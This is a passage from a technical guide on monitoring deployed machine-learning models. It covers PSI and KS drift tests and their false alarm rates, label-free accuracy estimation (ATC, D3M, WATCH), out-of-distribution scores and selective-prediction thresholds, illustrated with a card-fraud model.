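Chance alone can produce an alarming PSI in a small batch. If the reference set is large and nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by the batch size n approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so with ten bins the average PSI is about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 payments and 0.009 for 1,000.

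Lewis's thresholds do not account for this. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, complained that people use them without considering error rates, and Potgieter and colleagues later measured those rates in simulations with ten bins. With batches of 50, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of batches with no shift. With batches of 500, it almost never reached 0.25, even after a moderate shift that gave the population a true PSI of 0.1. A fixed threshold therefore raises false alarms when batches are small and misses moderate changes when they are large.

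With ten bins and a batch of size n, a PSI threshold of about 16.9/n gives a false alarm rate of 5%. This is 0.34 for a batch of 50 and 0.034 for a batch of 500. The chi-squared approximation behind this formula is poor for small batches. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a method that avoids it by drawing many random batches of size n from the reference shares, computing the PSI of each, and setting the threshold at the value that only 5% exceed.

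For a million payments, however, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.000017, and almost any real change will exceed it. KS has this problem too. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the p-value is 0.15%. The change is almost certainly real, but no bank would rebuild a model because of it. A large company needs to set a tolerance instead. Potgieter and colleagues build one into their test, which checks whether any bin's share has moved by more than a chosen number of percentage points.

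False alarms become more likely as the number of features grows, as they do for rule checks. If the card company tests 100 independent features each day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% here, and keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day at or below 5%, whether or not the features are independent. It also makes the tests less sensitive. For KS with a large reference set, correcting for 100 features raises the smallest gap that counts as significant by about half, so the detector needs about 2.2 times as much data to find the same change. Needing more data is a minor problem for a company with a million payments a day but a serious one for a hospital with 50 patients.

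Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over simulated months of monitoring. Each day the software drew a random batch from about 30,000 census records with 14 features and compared it with the reference data. Every batch came from the same data, so every alarm was false. In a separate experiment with batches of 200, Singh gradually raised the ages in the records by up to 20 years over ten days. The figures are averages over five runs. LSDD, the only tested detector not described above, directly estimates the difference between two distributions.

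| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |

In this test, PSI is useless on batches of fewer than about 200 records, and the chi-squared rule only partly explains why. If an alarm on any of the 14 features counts, the rule predicts about 7 false alarm days with batches of 100, far fewer than the actual 29. Census data contain rare categories and columns that are mostly zero, and the nearly empty bins these produce probably account for much of the difference. The set-up may also explain why MMD missed even a 20-year shift in age. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the features, and one column has values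 in the hundreds of thousands, which would hide a change in age.

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms but also reduces sensitivity. The detailed results do not support this. For KS, MMD and LSDD, the false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and the paper gives no detection rates for the corrected versions. Without a correction, 14 independent KS tests at the 5% level should have raised an alarm on about half of the 30 days, but the reported figure is 0.2 days, possibly because alibi-detect, one of the libraries Singh used, applies the correction to KS tests by default. The arithmetic behind the correction still holds, but this experiment adds no evidence for it.

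The study also uses only one small dataset and tests a shift in only one feature. Its healthy days are random draws from a fixed set of records, so they don't vary with weekends, holidays or sales. Real healthy days differ more from each other, so KS would probably raise more false alarms in a payment stream than it did in the study.

Even a corrected test raises false alarms if a team repeats it for long enough. At 5% a day, the card company would get about 18 a year. One solution is to treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The detector starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets some of it on each new batch, at odds that are fair or worse if the claim is true. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the team can check as often as it likes and raise an alarm at 20. In Oda's test, a detector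 of this kind raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer than repeated testing to detect real changes.

### Changes that do no harm

A correct alarm about a shift in the inputs can still be useless if the shift is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs taken from another. Their detectors found the shift, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

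Reacting to such alarms can waste money. In Oda's simulation of covariate shift, retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) reports that reacting can also make predictions worse. In its simulations, each stream had one sudden concept shift, and the model was reset at every alarm. More false alarms went with a higher error rate in 26 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and detector, and with a lower one in only two. Detection clearly helped when the shift was severe, but when it was mild, a model that kept learning without resets did about as well. Much of the harm came from discarding a working model, so an alarm does less harm if it only leads an engineer to look at the data.

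Input changes can be harmful, though. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports on fraud models whose performance fell steadily over four successive periods. The researchers found no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud, and they attribute the decline to the inputs alone. Their test could have missed a small concept shift, but input changes could plausibly cause such a decline on their own. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes input changes within the region covered by a model's training data from changes that bring in a new region, where the model is unlikely to do well. If the fraud model's training data included many large foreign payments, the new airline is probably harmless. If it included almost none, the model has little basis for its predictions, and PSI could be the same in both cases.

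Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check with a few labels whether a change has reduced the model's accuracy. The team takes the cases that the two-sample test's classifier most confidently identifies as new, obtains their correct answers, and measures the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the cases. The card company could phone a few hundred cardholders instead of waiting 60 days. Other methods test directly for a loss of accuracy rather than for change.

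## Estimating accuracy when correct answers are late or missing

A drift detector can show that payments have changed, but the card company needs to know whether its model now makes more mistakes. The company needs labels to count those mistakes, and the labels arrive about 60 days late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the outcome is known only when a loan matures. In the meantime, a team can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data or pay for a few labels early.

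### Labels that the model's own decisions hide

Waiting does not produce labels for the payments that the model blocks. Suppose that 2,000 of a day's million payments are fraudulent, and that the model blocks 3,000 payments, half of them fraudulent. The other 500 frauds go through, and cardholders report them. Sixty days later, the company has labels for the 997,000 approved payments. The model appears to catch no fraud, because the only frauds in this data are the 500 it missed, but it really catches 75%. The data also omits the 1,500 honest payments that the model blocked.

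The company can phone the cardholders, or it can approve a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. If it lets 1% through, it gains 30 labels a day, each of which represents 100 blocked payments. After a month it has 900 labels, enough to estimate the model's precision to within about three percentage points. However, it also lets through about 15 extra frauds a day. The company could exempt the largest payments to limit the loss, but then it would learn nothing about the model's decisions on those.

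### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal every failure

Two days with identical payments and scores can have very different error rates. Deng's proof implies that no detector can tell them apart without labels or an assumption about what has changed.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a team can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on unlabelled new data only if its assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation P(y|x) between inputs and correct answers in that data. This is true even if the team knows the labelled past data perfectly and also knows the distribution of the new inputs. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels makes an assumption of this kind, whether or not its designers state it.

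The choice of assumption can change the answer a lot. Take a stream of risky payments, 10% of them fraudulent, in which 80% of the frauds and 20% of the honest payments are foreign. A crude model labels every foreign payment as fraud. Then the share of foreign payments rises from 26% to 38%:

| | Before | After, if covariate shift | After, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign payments | 26% | 38% | 38% |
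| Fraud among foreign payments | 31% | 31% | 63% |
| Fraud among domestic payments | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Fraud overall | 10% | 13% | 30% |
| Model's error rate | 20% | 28% | 20% |

The last two columns have the same inputs, but the model has become worse in only one of them. A method that estimates the error rate correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

Solozobov tested the limit on 1.37 million loans that the lender Lending Club issued over 11 years. Artificially changing the loans' features raised the PSI of the features by up to 1.84. Changing only the outcomes had no effect on any of the four signals he tracked: the PSI of the scores, the PSI of the features, the uncertainty of the predictions and the distribution of confidence. None of these signals uses outcomes, so this result was guaranteed and is a check of the software, not additional evidence.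 The test also doesn't show how often real concept shifts are invisible. For example, thieves who find a new trick probably change the mix of payments too, which a detector may pick up.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match the true frequencies, so that 30% of the payments with a score of 0.3 are fraudulent. The scores of a calibrated model add up to the expected number of frauds:

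expected frauds caught = sum of the scores of blocked payments

expected frauds missed = sum of the scores of approved payments

If the 3,000 blocked payments have an average score of 0.5 and the 997,000 approved ones an average of 0.0005, the expected number of frauds is 1,500 among the blocked payments and about 500 among the approved ones. The company can therefore estimate the same evening that the model caught 75% of the day's fraud. This estimate is right only if the scores are still calibrated. For example, if thieves commit another 1,000 frauds through grocery purchases that the model scores at 0.0005, the estimate hardly changes.

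For a model that chooses between several classes, the corresponding estimate of accuracy is the average confidence in the chosen class. Garg and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on old data are usually not calibrated on new kinds of data. Their alternative, average thresholded confidence (ATC), learns a threshold t from labelled validation data:

1. Choose t so that the share of validation cases with confidence below t equals the model's error rate on those cases.
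2. Estimate the error rate on live data as the share of live cases with confidence below t.

Suppose that a model gets seven of these ten validation cases right:

| | Confidence in ten cases | Average confidence | Share below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 | 82% | 30% |
| Live | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55 | 77% | 50% |

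The error rate on the validation cases is 30%, so t can be 0.75. ATC then estimates that the model is right in 50% of the live cases, while the estimate from average confidence is 77%. For ATC's estimate to be correct, there only need to be as many wrong answers above t as right answers below it, and this must still hold after the shift.

Nothing guarantees this balance, but it often held well enough on the benchmarks that Garg and colleagues used. Across image and text datasets with several kinds of shift, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers say that ATC must fail on some shifts, which follows from their proof. ATC is also a poor fit for the fraud model, because a model that approves everything is already 99.8% accurate. The sums of scores are more useful in that case.

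A team that is willing to commit to one kind of shift can instead reweight its past errors. Under covariate shift,

live error rate = average over past cases of w(x) × [1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right]

where w(x) = P_live(x) / P_ref(x). In the table of foreign payments, each past foreign payment counts 38/26 = 1.46 times and each domestic one 62/74 = 0.84 times. The past errors were honest foreign payments (18% of all payments) and domestic frauds (2%), so the estimate is 0.18 × 1.46 + 0.02 × 0.84, or 28%. Under label shift, the weights are the ratios of the new class frequencies to the old ones, and the same past errors give 20%.

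### Disagreement between models

Models that are about equally accurate on past data mostly agree where those data are plentiful. On unfamiliar inputs, the past data constrain them less, so they disagree more. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this signal in a method called D3M, which has three stages:

1. **Train.** A neural network learns to classify the labelled data. Its last layer produces a normal distribution for each class's score instead of a single number. Averaging over these distributions gives the model's prediction, and sampling from them imitates a set of slightly different models.
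2. **Calibrate.** The software draws a batch of m healthy cases that were not used in training. It samples K alternative sets of predictions and computes how often each differs from the model's own: d_k = (number of cases where they differ) / m. It stores the largest of these rates, φ = max d_k, and repeats the process with many batches.
3. **Deploy.** The software computes φ for a batch of live cases. It raises an alarm if φ is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the stored values.

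With α = 0.10, about 10% of healthy batches raise an alarm. For example, if 90% of the healthy batches had a φ below 12%, a live batch with a φ of 19% would trigger an alarm. Once the model is live, D3M needs neither labels nor the training data, which helps when privacy rules prevent a team from keeping patients' records.

The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 images, and tissue slides from different hospitals. These are the detection rates with batches of 50 cases and α = 0.10:

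| Method | Heart patients | New CIFAR-10 images | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |

On the new CIFAR-10 images, the last three methods, all drift tests, raised alarms about as rarely as they would on healthy data. The disagreement methods did much better. Detectron, an earlier method, trains models to disagree with the deployed model on the new cases while staying accurate on the training data. It beat D3M in six of the nine combinations of dataset and batch size, but it needs the training data and has to train these models in production. D3M's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points in its detection rate on the heart patients over ten runs.

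A more realistic test used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. The researchers trained the model on records from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the live data. Performance clearly fell, and every method detected the shift. D3M's advantage in this dataset was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms.

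The mathematical guarantees cover an idealised version of D3M with two classes. They assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed, which rules out concept shift. D3M is also known to fail under covariate shift when some equally accurate model already disagrees with the deployed one on healthy data as much as any such model does on the new data. In that case φ does not rise, so the detection rate is about as low as the false alarm rate, and larger batches do not help. This failure is less likely when the deployed model is accurate before the shift.

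### Limiting false alarms over unlimited time

D3M raises false alarms at a steady rate for as long as it runs. A *sequential test*, such as the betting detector in Oda's study, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but Oda's detector reacts to any change in the data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a test designed to react only if the model's performance falls by more than a tolerance ε.

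The test needs labels. It compares an upper bound U₀ on the model's error rate in the reference data with a lower bound L_t on its average error rate since deployment, and raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε

Suppose that the model was wrong on 5% of n₀ = 10,000 labelled reference cases. One valid upper bound is

U₀ = 0.05 + √(ln(1/δ₀) / (2n₀))

where δ₀ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With δ₀ = 0.05, U₀ is 6.2%. If ε is two percentage points, the alarm comes when L_t passes 8.2%. The lower bound comes from a formula that holds at all times at once, except with probability δ₁. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ₀ + δ₁. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, provided that the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the labelled cases are independent random draws from the current data.

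Like DDM, the test is slow to notice a failure that starts late, because L_t refers to the average since deployment. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 300 days and then 15%, the average takes another 75 days to reach 7%, even if the team knows every label. Restarting the test each month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels that such a test needs. A second model predicts labels for the unlabelled cases, and a small set of true labels corrects the second model's bias:

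estimated error = (error on unlabelled cases, using predicted labels) + (error on labelled cases, using true labels) − (error on labelled cases, using predicted labels)

Suppose these three terms are 6%, 9% and 7%. On the labelled cases, the predicted labels understated the deployed model's error by two percentage points, so the estimate is 6 + 9 − 7 = 8%. The estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is, but it is more precise than using the true labels alone only if the second model is reasonably good. The full method multiplies both terms that use predicted labels by a factor η, learned from earlier data. If the second model is useless, η falls towards zero and the estimate depends only on the true labels.

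The researchers tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step:

| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier under growing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the image test. The predicted labels shortened the delay modestly, by about a fifth in that test and an eighth in the other test, although better second models shortened it more. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm on the language model came at about step 450. The researchers allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, which is lenient, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

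Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds for any shift and any second model, which is why they call it assumption-free, but it still requires the true labels to be a random sample of the same period's cases. The card company's ordinary labels don't meet this requirement because they are 60 days old and exclude blocked payments. A daily phone survey of randomly chosen cardholders would come much closer, as long as those who answer resemble those who don't.

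An alarm about accuracy is more useful if it also points to a cause. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build a betting test that can tell some causes apart. For each new labelled case, the software measures how far the prediction was from the correct answer. It then computes a p-value, the share of earlier cases with an error at least as large. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software multiplies its imaginary money by

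1 + b × (p − 0.5)

where b is −1, 0 or 1, and it fixes how to spread its money over these three bets before it knows p. With b = −1, it wins when errors are unusually large. If p is 0.1, its money grows by a factor of 1.4, so nine such cases in a row take it from one unit past 20, the alarm level for a 5% limit on false alarms.

To avoid alarms about harmless covariate shifts, WATCH weights earlier cases by w(x), the same ratio that corrects past errors. If large foreign payments become twice as common, each earlier one counts about twice as much in the p-value. The p-values then stay evenly spread as long as the model is no worse on such payments than it used to be. If the new payments have hardly any earlier counterparts, the weights can't compensate, and the test raises an alarm. A second betting test uses only the inputs. If the test on errors raises an alarm and the test on inputs doesn't,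 that suggests concept shift.

The researchers illustrate this with simulated patients and a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. WATCH raised no alarm when the patient population became somewhat younger, because young patients were common in the training data. It raised an alarm when the population became much older, and when the relation between age and risk changed, as it would if a new microbe mainly affected children. The test on inputs did not raise an alarm in that last case. The limit on false alarms depends on correct weights, which a team has to estimate from data. Earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs, which the researchers have since added. WATCH cannot bet on a payment until its label arrives, so it has the same 60-day delay.

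### Comparisons with drift tests

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) compares estimating errors with measuring change, using a neural network that estimates how a radio signal is distorted between a phone and a base station. The true distortion is unknown, but each transmission contains *pilots*, signals that the receiver knows in advance. To estimate the network's error, the researchers hid a quarter of the pilots from it, had it predict the distortion at those pilots, compared the predictions with noisy measurements and subtracted the expected noise.

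They set each detector to raise false alarms in 5% of windows under one familiar radio condition, then tried it under many others. A condition counted as harmful if the network's error was at least 1.5 times as large as in the familiar one, and as benign if it was at most 1.2 times as large:

| Detector | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |
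| Drift in the network's internal activity | 58% | 34% |
| Drift in the inputs | 38% | 31% |

Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor's rates to 96% and 8%. But it raised the drift detectors' alarm rates on benign windows to 60% and 53%, because more data gave them stronger evidence of real but harmless changes.

The result is clear, but it comes from a simulation, and the error monitor had an unusual advantage because every radio transmission comes with a few known answers, which payments lack. The study also shows that an error estimate can be good but measure the wrong kind of error. When the researchers used the estimate to switch between the neural network and a conventional method, the average error fell, but 33 to 39% of data blocks failed to decode, compared with 16 to 17% using the conventional method alone. The network's errors were smaller, but they were in a direction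 that harmed decoding more.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison without known answers on two *tabular foundation models*, TabPFN and TabICL. Such a model reads a table of labelled examples together with the new cases and predicts the missing labels without further training. The paper's detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a small labelled set while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict when the batch resembles the old data, so the error on the labelled set stays high. They conflict less when the batch differs from the old data, so CALD raises an alarm if this error is unusually low.

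They tested CALD and 15 other detectors on 14 shifts with batches of 128 cases. Seven shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and counted as harmful. All the detectors had a false alarm rate of 5% on unshifted data. Averaged over the shifts in each group, the alarm rates of CALD and three of the others were:

| Detector | Harmful shifts | Benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
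| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Low confidence in the predictions | 95% | 55% |
| Test on the model's class probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% |

One benign shift, in census data, raised accuracy by 9.4 points. CALD never raised an alarm on it, while low confidence and MMD always did. The researchers conclude that CALD has the best trade-off. This is probably true with TabICL, although CALD's lead over plain confidence is modest, but it has no lead with TabPFN. The researchers also used shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset. A real team would not have that data, but they report similar average results with a fixed rate.

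Some of these false alarms seem unavoidable. Accuracy falls only if more cases land where the model makes mistakes, but without labels a detector cannot identify those regions, so it can react to a shift anywhere in the input space.

### Failures in small groups

An average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the new airline accounts for 2% of payments, and the model's error rate rises from 5% to 25% on these payments but stays at 5% on the rest. The overall error rate rises to only 5.4%, so a test that tolerates a rise of two percentage points in the overall rate should not raise an alarm.

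The company therefore has to check groups separately, and each group needs its own labels. The formula for U₀ gives the number n that keeps the estimate within a margin m of the true error rate, except with probability δ:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2m²)

If the company checks 50 groups at δ = 0.05 each, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 92%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this but requires more labels:

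| Margin | Labels for one group | Labels per group when checking 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 350 |
| 5 points | 600 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 3,700 | 8,600 |

Correcting for 50 groups multiplies the number of labels needed per group by about 2.3, a much smaller increase than a narrow margin requires. Checking all 50 groups to within two percentage points takes about 430,000 labels, or 8,600 per group. The formula gives a high number because it must hold for every possible error rate. If the true rate is near 5%, a normal approximation gives about 1,100 labels per group. In either case, sampling each group separately takes fewer labels than sampling randomly from all payments, because a group with 0.1% of the traffic would receive only one in a thousand of the labels from a random sample.

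Methods that need no labels can also fail in small groups. A model can be calibrated overall but wrong within each group. Suppose that two equally large groups of payments all score 0.10, but 5% of one group and 15% of the other are fraudulent. The expected number of frauds is right until the riskier group makes up a larger share of payments. When a shift affected particular subgroups, CALD's results also depended on the model it used. With TabICL, it detected 100% of the shifts on tissue slides and 99% on a set of bird photographs, but with TabPFN it detected only 19% and 46%. The researchers suspect that the part of TabPFN that CALD retrains is too small to pick up such differences.

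The model's own decisions can make its accuracy on a group impossible to check. If it blocks nearly every payment from one country, the company gets almost no labels from there, and the model can keep wrongly blocking that country's honest customers for years. To detect this, the company would have to reserve some of its phone calls and random approvals for that country.

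## Flagging single inputs the model may get wrong

Accuracy estimates and drift tests apply to batches of inputs, such as an hour of payments. A team may also want to check each request before using the model's prediction, so that the software can use its fallback for requests the model may get wrong.

### Scores for one prediction

The last layer of a neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes a number for each class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

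p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The most common scores use these logits or probabilities, the network's *features* (the values h in the layer before the logits), or the outputs of several models:

| Score | Formula | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max p_k | Low |
| Entropy, H(p) | −Σ p_k ln p_k | High |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z_k) | High |
| Feature distance | min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | High |
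| Ensemble disagreement | H(average of p) − average of H(p) | High |

The maximum softmax probability is the model's confidence in its chosen class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a simple baseline in 2016, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats it as the standard one.

Energy keeps some information that softmax discards. Inputs with logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both have a top softmax probability of about 0.67, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Their energies are about −2.4 and −12.4. Familiar inputs tend to produce large logits, so an energy detector may flag the first input and accept the second, while a softmax detector gives both the same score. Some papers leave out the minus sign in the definition of energy, which reverses the direction of the score.

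In the feature distance, μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and S is a matrix that describes how the features vary. If the features are uncorrelated, a feature with a standard deviation of 2 that differs from its class average by 6 adds (6/2)² = 9 to the distance.

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting weights. Suppose one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own entropy is only 0.33, and the difference, 0.37 before rounding the entropies, measures their disagreement. If both models had given 0.5 and 0.5, the average would have the same entropy but the disagreement would be zero. Both models' outputs would then suggest that the input is ambiguous, and training more models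 would not help.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers use these scores to detect either inputs unlike the training data or inputs the model gets wrong. These groups overlap only partly. The fraud model may correctly score the first payment from a new type of terminal, even though that payment is unlike the training data. It may also confidently give 0.03 to a familiar-looking payment made by a thief who copies the cardholder's habits.

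Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a detector should find the model's wrong answers rather than out-of-distribution inputs. Their example is a model that classifies 94% of ordinary test images correctly. As they brighten the images in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80%, 55% and 38%. There is no obvious point at which the images become out-of-distribution, and a detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

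They then asked how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They built 27 test sets by combining three standard image datasets with new classes, altered images and images crafted to mislead the model, and ran two networks on each. Because they knew which images came from outside the original dataset, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those. With new classes, where every answer on an unfamiliar image is wrong, this detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. With altered and crafted images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

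The 7% figure depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test, which may be far lower in live traffic. Suppose 1% of inputs belong to new classes and the model is wrong on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, the perfect detector catches 100 errors and misses the other 495, or 83% of all errors.

Real detectors also miss many of the unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this happens because a classifier learns only enough to separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped. The feature distance had an *AUROC* of 0.54, meaning that a random dog had a 54% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a random familiar image. Guessing gives 50%.

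Another weakness of the softmax and energy scores is that they measure doubt about which known class is right, rather than whether the image is unfamiliar. Familiar photographs that show several objects cause such doubt, while an unfamiliar image may cause none. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images, scores of this kind also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

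Ensembles do not remove the problem, because their models become more alike as the training data grow and may also agree on unfamiliar inputs. Another remedy is to train the model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. In one of the researchers' experiments, this improved detection on most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. It would do more harm than good for a team that mainly expects new lighting or cameras.

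### Which score finds the most errors

Papers on confidence, unfamiliar inputs and ensembles have long used separate tests, so they rarely compared their methods with each other. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compares methods from all three areas. They include the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, entropy, feature distance, three methods that train a network to produce a confidence score, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and combines the results.

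The researchers used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They tested ordinary images, new subtypes of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and entirely new classes. To measure the results they used two quantities:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the score helps separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

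No method beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. Softmax confidence, from a single run or averaged over dropout runs, was the best score or close to it on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. These are some of the AURC values for a vision transformer, a common type of image network:

| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wildlife photographs | 8.6% | 18.8% |
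| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images with corruptions | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 images mixed with new classes | 20.8% | 18.5% |

AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* removes the effect of accuracy by subtracting the best AURC possible at that accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues keep accuracy in the measure because some methods change the model itself. On CIFAR-10, for example, ConfidNet separated right from wrong answers better than dropout did, but dropout made the model more accurate and left fewer undetected errors overall. The combined measure is more useful to a team choosing a complete system.

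The comparison also showed that rounding can make the score less useful. When one logit is much larger than the others, the computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank the most confident answers. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of images at the usual 32-bit precision. The AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.86, compared with 0.95 at 64-bit precision. Storing the logits in 16 bits to save space would lower it to 0.69.

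Later benchmarks support the result for errors, but their results for unfamiliar inputs are more complicated. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores. Simple probability scores were again best at finding errors on ordinary test images, on both of the main network types tested. For new classes, the best score depended on the network and on how much the new classes differed from the training classes. On convolutional networks, an older type of image network, energy and the largest logit did best when the classes were similar, and scores based on features became more competitive when they were very different. On vision transformers, many of the best scores measured how much of an input's features could not be reconstructed from the main patterns in the training data.

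A team can't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of good scores for flagging them, using only measurements of the trained network. This worked when they moved from one convolutional network to another. On vision transformers and a set of ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

Combining scores can make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well five scores separated its errors from its correct answers. The AUROC was 0.923 for both softmax confidence and entropy, 0.822 for a simple feature distance, and only 0.881 for a combination of all three. The test was small, with one network and a basic distance, but its result agrees with the larger benchmarks. To find errors among known classes, a team should start with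 softmax confidence and add another score only if it helps on its own data. All these comparisons use images, so they are weaker evidence for a fraud model.

### From a tolerated error rate to a threshold

*Selective prediction* means using a model's answer only when a score is good enough. The card company already does this when it sends payments with middling scores to an analyst. To choose a threshold, a team needs labelled cases that it did not use for training. Suppose that it has 1,000 of them:

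| Accept if confidence is at least | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 24 | 80% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 950 | 57 | 95% | 6% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% |

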